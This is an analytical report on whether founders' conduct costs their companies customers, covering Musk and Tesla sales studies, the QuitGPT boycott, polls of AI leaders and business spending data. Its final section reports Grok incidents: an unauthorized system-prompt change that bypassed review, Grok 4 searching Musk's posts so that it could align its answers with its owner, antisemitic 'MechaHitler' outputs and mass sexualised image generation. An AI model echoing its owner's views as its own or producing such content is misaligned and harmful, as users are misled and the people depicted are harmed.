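The 67% and 83% figures are relative to the cars Tesla actually sold, about 1.5 million in the period (1.255 million divided by 0.83, or 1.024 million divided by 0.67). Without the effect, it would have sold between 2.5 million and 2.8 million, so it lost 40% to 45% of its potential sales because of Musk's politics. Both models show the loss growing over time. By the first quarter of 2025, monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without the effect, so Tesla was selling two of every five cars it could have sold.

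### Is a million too many?

Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that industry analysts were sceptical of the estimate, which implies sales of 1 million to 1.1 million cars a year for two and a half years. Axios compares this with Tesla's best year in the United States, 2023, when it sold about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales, and had been adding factories and delivery centres until sales flattened. This shows that Tesla could probably have built the cars, but not that people would have bought them, because carmakers' plans are often optimistic.

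The main alternative explanation is that Tesla's cars were getting old while rivals brought out new ones. Both models partly account for this. If an ageing range had put off Democrats and Republicans equally, the state-and-month term would have removed the effect from the estimate. But Democrats were buying most of the electric cars, so new electric rivals gave them more reason to leave Tesla than they gave Republicans, many of whom were not considering an electric car. The triple-difference model attributes any such extra switching among Democrats to Musk. The similar trends before October 2022 are only limited evidence against this problem, because many of the rival cars arrived later.

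The linear model also fails to account for the end of early sales booms. CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) suggests that many people who wanted a Tesla already had one. Sales would then slow first in the counties that had bought the most Teslas, which were Democratic, and the model would wrongly count the slowdown as a political reaction. Despite its headline, the article concludes that the estimate "does sound about right".

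The economists' figures for California suggest that the straight-line estimate is too high. Using only that state's data, they calculated that Tesla would have sold about 139,700 more cars there in the first quarter of 2025 without Musk's politics. That is hard to believe, since Tesla sold an average of about 168,000 cars a quarter in the whole country in 2023. They also found almost no switching in California to other electric cars or plug-in hybrids, which is odd if the lost customers were environmentally minded drivers who objected only to Musk.

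The economists also assumed that Republicans did not react to Musk at all, because the two models can measure only the difference between the parties. They checked this assumption against a YouGov poll from March 2025. Among Democratic voters, 71% said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not own a Tesla or would not consider one, and 2% said he attracted them. Among Republican voters, 7% said he put them off and 3% said he attracted them. Allowing for these answers changed the estimated loss only slightly, by between −5% and +8%.

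If no Republicans left, however, all the lost buyers must have been Democrats. In early 2025 Tesla lost 60% of the buyers it would otherwise have had, so if Democrats would have made up three-quarters of its customers, four out of five of them must have gone elsewhere. That is a far stronger reaction than consumer boycotts usually produce. It is close to the 71% in the poll, but many of those respondents would never have bought a Tesla anyway.

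The linear and triple-difference models agree, but this is weaker support than it appears, because both use the same counties and starting date, and the triple-difference model takes its one-for-one switching from the linear one. The result still deserves weight, because the trend in Democratic counties reversed at about the time opinion turned against Musk, the fall sped up in late 2024 when he campaigned for Trump, and it did not extend to Tesla's rivals. The estimate could be too low in one respect, since it leaves out people whom Musk put off regardless of party. On balance, the evidence that he reduced Tesla's sales is good, but a million lost sales is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. Gillingham and colleagues had not published a revised version by August 2026.

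### Musk and the German far right

The effect of Musk's politics is easier to isolate in Germany, because his involvement there began suddenly and he had no role in its government. In December 2024 he wrote on X that only the AfD, a far-right party, could save Germany. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) found that German searches for Musk together with the AfD jumped within weeks, whereas his support for Trump from July 2024 had caused no comparable rise.

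The three economists compared monthly Tesla registrations in Germany's 400 districts from January 2024 to July 2025. Before the endorsement, Teslas sold best where the Green Party was strong, but sales in AfD-leaning and other districts moved in parallel. The Yale study could not show parallel trends for American counties. After the endorsement, Tesla's sales in the quarter of districts where the AfD was strongest rose by about 30% relative to the rest, or roughly two cars per district per month. The economists found no such effect when they repeated the analysis as if the endorsement had happened one or two years earlier.

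A relative rise in Tesla sales in districts with more AfD voters can mean only that sales fell less there than elsewhere. If sales fall by 50% in one district and by 35% in another, they have risen by 30% in the second relative to the first. To estimate the overall change, Buggle and colleagues compared Tesla with a weighted mix of other electric brands that had tracked its past sales. They found that Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars in the first half of 2025 than expected from this comparison, a shortfall of 63%. This estimate would be too high if every lost customer bought one of the comparison brands, so they also give a lower figure of 6,500 cars, worth at least €241 million.

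The economists acknowledge that this total is less reliable than the comparison between districts. Tesla's German sales vary widely from quarter to quarter, and in early 2025 the company stopped its Model Y production lines for several weeks to introduce a new version. The pause reduced supply everywhere, which would look like a loss of customers in a comparison with other brands. But it cannot easily explain why sales held up better where the AfD was popular.

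It is unclear where Tesla's lost German buyers went. Rivals' electric cars did not sell noticeably better in Green-leaning districts, whereas the Yale economists found that rivals in the United States gained almost one sale for each that Tesla lost. This may be partly because the American figure includes hybrids and the German one does not. Some Germans may also have put off buying a car.

Existing owners hardly reacted. Private listings of used Teslas on a large German website did not rise more in left-leaning districts than elsewhere. Buggle and colleagues attribute this to the trouble of giving up a car that works well and replacing it, whereas someone who has not yet bought can just choose another brand. Embarrassed owners could instead put a sticker reading "I bought this car before I knew Elon was crazy" on their bumper.

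A survey of 633 US adults fits the same pattern. *Elon Musk's 'polarizing and partisan actions' may have cost Tesla* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that liberals were less willing to buy a Tesla than another electric car, especially if they disliked Musk. Conservatives were not keen on any electric car, whatever they thought of him. So Musk lost potential customers on the left without gaining many on the right, which is why Tesla had no buycott like Goya's.

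### Sales since the study ended

The Yale data end in April 2025. Musk left the government the next month. That autumn Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told CNBC that the public impression of him spending time in government had faded, according to a Reuters report in TribLive. If politics had been the main problem, sales should have begun to recover.

Tesla's European sales recovered in 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026) reports that registrations in the European Union rose by about two-thirds in the first eight months of the year, after a slump in 2025 that it attributes partly to the backlash against Musk. The Model Y became the best-selling car of any kind in France. In September, registrations across the EU, Britain and four neighbouring countries were 72.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Logs Surge in European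 Monthly Sales* (2026). The recovery was uneven, with October rises of 248% in Sweden, 131% in Norway and 34% in Denmark, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Sales Rebound in Multiple European Countries in October* (2026).

Most of that growth came from the growth of the whole market. Electric car sales in the EU rose 50% in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026). If Tesla's sales grew by two-thirds while the market grew by half, its market share rose by only about a tenth, though the two periods differ by two months. Part of that gain may come from the comparison with early 2025, when the new Model Y was not yet widely available. The rebound therefore suggests that the backlash did not keep growing, contrary to what the linear model would predict, but it cannot show how many customers came back.

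American sales are even harder to interpret because a federal tax credit for electric car buyers ended in September 2025. Carscoops' *America Bought Fewer EVs in Q1* (2026) reports that US electric car sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 27% lower than a year earlier, although Tesla still sold more than all its rivals combined. Tesla sold about 124,800 cars in the second quarter, 6.4% more than in the first, according to InsideEVs' *U.S. EV Sales Rebound To Their Highest Level*. At the rate of those two quarters, it would sell about 480,000 cars in a year, roughly 28% fewer than in 2023. The lost tax credit, older models and Musk's politics could each explain some of that drop, and no study has yet separated their effects for 2026.

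Tesla delivered 486,532 cars worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 2.1% below the record set a year earlier, when Americans were hurrying to use the tax credit, according to *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates* (Lambert, 2026).

### Why the share price did not follow

Tesla's share price often moved in the opposite direction to its sales. The shares rose by about 11% over 2025, even though the company delivered fewer cars than in 2024. The shares then fell by more than 21% between January and the start of October 2026, as European sales recovered.

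Investors were mostly paying for Musk's plans for AI, driverless taxis and humanoid robots. BNN Bloomberg put Tesla's value at about $1.4 trillion and noted that it depended heavily on those plans, although cars still brought in most of the revenue. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was flat at $28.05 billion, while operating income fell by 56% as spending on AI and robots grew. A shareholder who expects most of the profit to come from robots in the 2030s has little reason to sell over lost car sales.

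Musk's politics could also raise Tesla's share price. The shares rose nearly 15% on the day after Trump's election in November 2024, and fell about 14% in a day in June 2025 when Trump and Musk quarrelled. Both moves make sense if investors thought a friendly administration would help Tesla, for example by making it easier to put driverless cars on the road. Musk's politics could therefore please shareholders while losing customers, so the share price is a poor measure of how his politics affected sales.

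### What carries over to AI products

Tesla's experience shows that a chief executive's politics can hurt sales badly if they offend the company's core customers for years. Musk's views were the opposite of those of Tesla's most loyal buyers, and for more than two years he kept them in the news through X, an election campaign and a government job. Few AI leaders have done anything comparable, and chatbots have no customer base as clearly Democratic as Tesla's was. Rogelberg reports that Gillingham's advice to other chief executives was "don't antagonize your core customers", but to follow it, an AI company would first have to know who its core customers are.

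Cars are also unusually likely to provoke this kind of reaction. Buggle and colleagues argue that a car signals its owner's values because it is expensive and seen in public. The gun-rights experiment suggests that private purchases such as chatbot subscriptions can be affected too, but chatbot users don't face the stares from strangers, and in some places vandalism, that Tesla drivers faced in 2025.

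Cars and chatbots also differ in price. Someone choosing a car may think about it for weeks, and a lost customer may not buy again for years. A chatbot subscription costs about as much as a takeaway meal, and many people use the free version, so customers have less reason to deliberate. But subscribers can also cancel at once and return the following month, with almost none of the selling costs that kept German owners in their Teslas. A backlash against an AI company might therefore affect existing customers sooner than Tesla's did, and also end sooner.

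Tesla and AI companies are most alike in how easily customers can find a substitute. American drivers who rejected Tesla had plenty of other electric and hybrid cars to choose from, and people who dislike one AI company's leader can choose among several chatbots of similar quality. A business that has built its software around one company's model can't switch as easily.

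## Do people and businesses leave an AI product because of who runs the company?

Few people or businesses seem to have left an AI product because of its leader, although chatbots are far easier to replace than cars. The nearest AI equivalent of the Tesla backlash was QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to stop using ChatGPT. It began in early February 2026 over a founder's political donation and grew a few weeks later over a company contract, so the two reactions can be compared.

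### The QuitGPT campaign

A loose coalition of activists urged subscribers to cancel ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The call came just after public records revealed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Trump. Futurism reports that the activists also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, using a ChatGPT-powered tool.

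OpenAI responded that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves. Brockman said he and his wife had become politically active in 2025 to support American innovation and dialogue between the government and the technology industry, according to Everything-PR, a trade site that drew on reporting by Wired.

The QuitGPT organisers' counts are little help in judging the campaign's size. In its first weeks they claimed 17,000 pledges on their website and, by another count, 700,000 supporters. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports a later claim of 1.5 million people, including those who only shared a message or registered on the site.

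The campaign became much better known at the end of the month. On 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because of its limits on military use of Claude. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) put the contract at $200 million. Hours after Anthropic lost it, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits that Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes as similar.

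*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that 295% more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on the Saturday than on the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

A 295% rise means about four times as many people deleted the app on the Saturday as on the Friday, but Lee doesn't give the number of deletions. US daily use of the app was 2% lower on Sunday 1 March than on Monday 23 February, and visits to the website were 17% lower. Part of these falls is the ordinary difference between a weekend and a working day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use ChatGPT in a web browser.

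Three tracking firms disagree about whether Claude overtook ChatGPT in downloads that weekend. Appfigures estimated that Claude moved ahead on Saturday, and Sensor Tower estimated that it did so on Monday. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT was still ahead on both Saturday and Sunday. All three firms rely on estimates because Apple doesn't publish download figures.

### The donation or the contract?

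Brockman's donation is founder conduct, since he gave his own money and the gift had nothing to do with the product. The Pentagon deal is a company decision, which would have angered the same people under any chief executive. Users reacted much more strongly to the deal. In the 30 days before it, deletions changed by an average of 9% from one day to the next, according to Lee. Those days included roughly the first three weeks of QuitGPT, when the campaign was mainly about the donation. The 295% jump in deletions came on the first full day after the deal.

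This comparison is not quite fair, because far fewer people had heard of the donation. The campaign may also have prepared some users to leave when a bigger story came along. Some of the anger about the contract was directed at Altman, who had just said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and then took the work Anthropic had lost. A few days later he wrote on X that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

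Admiration for Amodei probably explains little of Claude's rise, because half of Americans said in an April 2026 poll that they weren't familiar with him. Many of those who switched must have been reacting to the dispute, or to the attention it brought to a product they had never tried.

Claude was already growing fast before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the US App Store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) attributes its success largely to better products and app-install campaigns. The share of users who gave up on Claude fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February. On Apptopia's figures, Claude's share of US daily users of the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, then to 10% in March. That share multiplied by about two and a half in the month before the boycott peaked and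 again in the month after.

Even so, Claude's growth would probably have slowed sooner without the dispute, because such growth is harder to sustain from a larger base. Similarweb, another tracking firm, also cautioned that other factors may have contributed to Claude's surge.

### Did the shift last?

ChatGPT's share of US daily app users was already falling by about 2.5 percentage points a month, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. It fell another 3.3 points in March, to 38.7%, according to Apptopia. If the earlier pace would otherwise have continued, the boycott accounts for less than one point of March's drop. The seven apps' combined US daily users grew by 5% that month, so the number using ChatGPT fell by only about 3%.

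Claude's share rose six points in March, nearly twice what ChatGPT lost, so some of its new users must have come from other apps or been new to chatbots. Grok's share fell by almost two points, although nobody was campaigning against it. Many people also use several chatbots, so downloading Claude doesn't necessarily mean leaving ChatGPT.

ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. In May 2026 it became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that it had more than 1.1 billion by the end of that month, against 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Even if all 1.5 million people in QuitGPT's count had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.14% of its users. In September 2026 people opened ChatGPT a record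 61.35 billion times on the web and in apps, more than 81% of the total for six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

Claude kept most of its gain. Its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April, according to Statcounter data reported by TechRadar (2026). Goya's buycott, by contrast, ended within three weeks. This is probably because some of the people who downloaded Claude in support found they preferred it, whereas Trump supporters who had stocked up on Goya beans had no reason to buy more.

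### Polls about AI leaders

Polls about individual leaders are a second way to test whether opinions of founders affect use. In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 US adults, "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion of each of the following technology executives?" The table compares these ratings with Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), in which people reported the AI tools they had used in the past 30 days. The ratings come from Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

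| Leader | Favourable | Unfavourable | Not familiar with him | Product | Used it in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 18% | 28% | 31% | ChatGPT | 45% |
| Elon Musk | 34% | 47% | 2% | Grok | 8% |
| Dario Amodei | 12% | 13% | 50% | Claude | 9% |

Product use doesn't follow the leaders' ratings. Musk has more admirers than Altman and Amodei combined, but Grok has the fewest users of the three products. ChatGPT leads the market, with about five times as many users as either rival, even though more people dislike Altman than like him. Three products are too few to establish a pattern, and the totals don't show whether the people who dislike Altman are the ones who avoid ChatGPT.

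Mark Zuckerberg was not in these results, but Morning Consult asked 1,800 US voters for their overall opinion of him in a December 2025 poll for Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the largest technology companies. His rating was 33% favourable and 49% unfavourable, while Altman's was 26% favourable and 30% unfavourable, with 44% offering no opinion. In Verasight's June survey, 11% of respondents said they used Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

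Young adults appear even more hostile. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 who they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 71% said they didn't trust Zuckerberg, 70% Musk and 69% Altman. According to TechSpot, the rest said they did.

Each pair adds up to 100%, so the poll seems to have offered no way to answer "I don't know him". That may explain why Amodei scored 24% for trust, below Musk, even though few people disliked him in Verasight's poll. Someone who had never heard of him would probably choose "don't trust", so the headline numbers mix dislike with unfamiliarity.

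Even so, 13% of 18- to 29-year-olds had used Grok, compared with 5% to 7% of older adults. Gemini was the most popular chatbot in the younger group, used by 55%, though only 26% trusted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

People who distrust all the leaders have no reason to choose an AI product based on who runs the company. In a November 2026 survey, 33% of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group the pollster asked about (Ludwig 2026, *Key finding*). A user who lacks that confidence might give up AI altogether, but would gain little by switching from Altman's company to Zuckerberg's.

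Opinions of Musk divide by party, as the NBC polls showed, whereas the Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that majorities in both parties disliked Zuckerberg. When opinion is divided, some people can boycott a product while others buy it in support, and Grok may have attracted some users because of Musk.

OpenAI's reputation has also begun to divide along party lines. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies' reputations, its score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies, so it probably reflects the industry's closeness to the Trump administration more than anything Altman or Brockman did. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100, although only 9% of respondents in Verasight's June survey had used Claude.

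### Which AI companies businesses pay

Payment records are a better guide to business customers than surveys, because they record what companies did. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and payment software, counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer in a month. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, as Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives the figures for October 2026:

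| Developer | Share of businesses paying it | Change from September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.8% | +1.1 points |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | flat |
| xAI, now called SpaceXAI | 6.3% | +2.2 points |
| Any AI provider | 56.8% | +1 point |

The first two rows add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that pay for AI, pay both companies. If these customers dislike Altman or Amodei, they can send more of their work to the other company without cancelling anything. A reaction could therefore show up in spending before it showed up in this table.

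Ramp's customers are not typical of American business. Kharazian notes that in his data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of that 1% are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. A campaign that got millions of casual users to switch products could therefore affect Anthropic's revenue less than the opinions of a few hundred engineering managers.

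### Is Musk the reason xAI is behind?

About seven times as many businesses pay Anthropic as pay xAI. Simpler explanations than Musk's reputation account for much of the gap. His reputation may also contribute, since nearly half of Americans view him unfavourably and he has fallen out with many of the companies that might buy from him.

Musk started xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and its models were weak at coding, the task businesses pay most for. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff frequently used Claude to write code.

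That August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. According to Pearl, The Information cited five anonymous insiders in reporting that Musk told Cursor's staff his AI company had "fallen behind" and that Grok badly needed to catch up. A founder is unlikely to tell new employees that customers are avoiding him, so the remark alone is weak evidence that the product was the problem. The purchase is stronger evidence, because $60 billion is a lot to spend on fixing a problem that Musk could not have blamed on his reputation.

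In October 2026 Musk also announced that Grok Bot, xAI's agent app, would use the best model for each task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his reason as "Whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". If customers had liked Grok's models and objected only to Musk, using a competitor's model under the same brand would not have helped.

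Price seems a less likely explanation. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that Kharazian classes as frontier models took 69.5% of businesses' AI spending in October, even as cheaper alternatives multiplied. Businesses were willing to pay more for quality, so a lower price alone would not have brought many to Grok.

The best evidence that Musk's behaviour doesn't greatly affect sales is how quickly xAI grew once its products improved. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month, while Musk's politics stayed much the same. Kharazian attributes the growth to Grok's coding tools and Grok Bot, and considers xAI a plausible third competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thinks investors overreacted when they marked the business down after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, because he sees no sign that companies will buy less from Musk once Trump leaves office.

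Ramp's data can't show which businesses considered Grok and rejected it because of Musk. Large, cautious companies may have done so, though Grok's offensive outputs also gave them a product-related reason to reject it. xAI might be larger with a different owner, but the figures suggest that buyers' opinions of Musk slow its growth without preventing it.

### Advertisers on X

Business customers left Twitter in large numbers after Musk bought it in October 2022. Several large advertisers stopped spending within weeks, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Advertising had brought in about $4.5 billion in 2021, close to nine-tenths of Twitter's revenue.

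A second wave of advertisers left in November 2023, after Musk endorsed a post that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. Apple, Disney and IBM were among those that suspended their advertising. Musk later called his post foolish and denied being antisemitic, but in the same interview he used an obscenity to tell the departing advertisers that he didn't want them back.

The advertisers had a business reason to leave as well as a moral one. Musk had loosened moderation, and just before the second wave the campaign group Media Matters reported that brands' advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi content. X disputed the group's methods and sued it. Advertisers buy space next to other people's posts, so looser moderation made the product worse for them. The losses in 2022 and 2023 were therefore a reaction to the service as well as to Musk, although his own post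 clearly set off the second wave.

Many advertisers came back to X after Trump's election, when Musk was close to the president. In March 2025 the research firm Emarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow by 16.5% that year to about $2.3 billion, its first rise since the takeover but still only about half the 2021 figure. Emarketer thought some companies were spending on X to avoid legal or regulatory trouble, since X had sued a group of advertisers in 2024 for what it called an illegal boycott. Companies may therefore buy from a founder out of fear, which rarely motivates consumers.

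### When customers can act on dislike

Customers can act on a dislike most easily when switching takes little effort, a rival sells something nearly as good, and other people can see their choice. X's advertisers met all three conditions. A company can move its advertising budget to Google or Meta in a day, and its customers can photograph its advertisement beside an offensive post. Unlike a person using ChatGPT at home, a company that stayed risked its reputation.

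Chatbot users meet the first two conditions but not the third. Switching even became easier during the boycott, because Anthropic released a feature that let new users import what another chatbot had remembered about them. The gun-rights experiment suggested that being seen by acquaintances makes little difference, but advertisers are seen by millions. Perhaps more important, many chatbot users don't know who runs the company. The Pentagon deal was front-page news for a few days, while a rival offered itself as the alternative, and people switched during those days.

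Palantir, which sells governments and companies software for combining and analysing their data, shows that dislike of an executive matters little when the conditions for customers to leave are missing. Its co-founder and chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors in February 2025 that part of the company's purpose was "to scare enemies and on occasion kill them". In the CNBC poll, 81% of young adults said they didn't trust him, the worst result of the nine executives. Yet Palantir's revenue grew by 56% in 2025, to about $4.5 billion, and its US revenue grew by about 75%.

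A company that has built its operations around Palantir's software would need months to replace it, and few competitors sell a close equivalent. Most of Palantir's commercial customers can use the software without the public noticing. Some customers, especially in the US military, may even like Karp's bluntness. The people who answer polls about him almost never decide whether to buy the software.

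Palantir's sales outside the United States grew much more slowly in 2025, at about 20%. In Europe, newspapers and parliaments scrutinise public bodies' choice of suppliers, so the third condition holds there. The magazine Republik reported in 2025 that Swiss federal bodies had repeatedly turned Palantir down, and that an army review had warned that US authorities might gain access to the army's data. Palantir disputed the reporting. Other European buyers went ahead, including NHS England, which gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million in 2023 despite doctors' objections.

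The Swiss concern was about American law, which can require a US company to hand over data it holds abroad. Karp's remarks may make European officials more wary, but a US company with a quieter chief executive would face the same objection.

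## What happens when a founder's views and choices reach the product?

Musk's opinions and taste have affected what Grok writes and draws, whereas his politics made no difference to how a Tesla drove. Grok's failures since 2025 have led to lawsuits, investigations and temporary bans. Officials seem to have reacted mostly to the product rather than to Musk's reputation, though he had an unusually large part in shaping the product.

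### How opinions get into a model

A company shapes a chatbot's answers at several stages. It chooses the text the model learns from, then rewards the kinds of answer it prefers, which is called fine-tuning. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It may let the model search the web, which lets the results affect its answers, and it can add filters that block certain requests or outputs.

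A founder with strong views can influence any of these stages. Redesigning a car takes years, but editing a system prompt takes minutes and can change the answers that millions of people receive that day. Musk has been open about wanting Grok to challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy on race, gender and politics, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

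Musk could have contributed to a Grok failure through his views, his decisions about Grok's limits, or his public remarks during the failure. The remarks are founder conduct and the limits are business decisions. A founder's views are harder to classify because they can influence a model without anyone deciding that they should.

### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are the victims of organised killing. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a podcast that had asked for a baseball player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted.

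xAI explained the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports the company's admission that the change had got round its review process. xAI promised more checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts. But it did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

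xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February 2025, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. That time the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

Musk grew up in South Africa and had posted claims of a genocide of white people there, so the topic inserted into Grok matched his views. That is not evidence that he ordered the change. An employee may have wanted to please or embarrass him, and outsiders could not tell which because xAI named nobody. The incident was unrelated to how much freedom Grok gave its users, and xAI, not Musk, gave the explanation.

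### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

In early July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had greatly improved Grok. Its published prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI removed the instruction and later apologised, blaming an update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Both accounts may be true, but people try to goad every popular chatbot, so Musk's does not explain why Grok gave way so easily.

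Musk's influence is easier to trace here than in May. He had complained for years that chatbots were too politically correct, and xAI had put that complaint into Grok's instructions. Outsiders knew this only because the company had started publishing its prompts after the earlier scandal.

### Searches for Musk's opinions

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts. Some users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. Willison, an independent AI researcher, asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches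 on abortion and immigration, although Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk.

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, was that the model reasoned as follows when someone asked what it thought. As an AI it had no opinion, but xAI had made it, so it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt to prevent this.

If that explanation is right, a founder's opinions can reach a product without anyone intending it. The model only had to be able to identify its company's owner and search his posts. Musk posts on almost every political subject, often many times a day, which gave the model more to copy than a quieter founder would have.

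Bad publicity can affect a model's answers in the same way. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the antisemitic posts, and answered "MechaHitler".

### Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, has a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), xAI began letting all users edit images in December 2025. People on X could then tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to undress the person.

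The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group looked at a random sample of 20,000 out of roughly 4.6 million images, as Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, explains, and scaled up what it found:

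estimated total = 4.6 million × (matching images in the sample ÷ 20,000)

The estimates imply that the sample contained about 13,000 sexualised images, about 100 of which appeared to show children. Sampling error hardly affects the estimate for all sexualised images because it is based on so many examples. The estimate for children is based on only about 100, so sampling error could move it by about a fifth either way, to between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

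The estimates depend more on what the group counted than on chance. Its definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear or underwear. It did not examine users' requests, so the 3 million may include willing adults and people who don't exist. The group also judged age by appearance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but it is an estimate, and some of the images might not meet the legal definition. X sued the group in 2023 over earlier research, and a judge dismissed the case the next year. Still, even a tenth of the 23,000 would mean more than 2,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

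Reports to the US hotline for child exploitation increased at the same time. According to Oregon's lawsuit, as summarised by Silverman, xAI and X together sent the hotline 116,850 reports in December and 220,234 in January. The increase may be partly because the companies looked harder once the story broke.

Musk's political opinions had little to do with the images, but his views on what Grok should be allowed to generate may have mattered a lot. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. Neither proves that Musk made these choices himself. The best public evidence that he sets the limits is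 his statement in March 2026, quoted by PC Gamer: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine."

Musk's public response probably made things worse. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he first laughed at the altered images and praised X's user growth. He also warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He later said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because many of the images at issue showed people in bikinis or underwear.

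### Did the new limits work?

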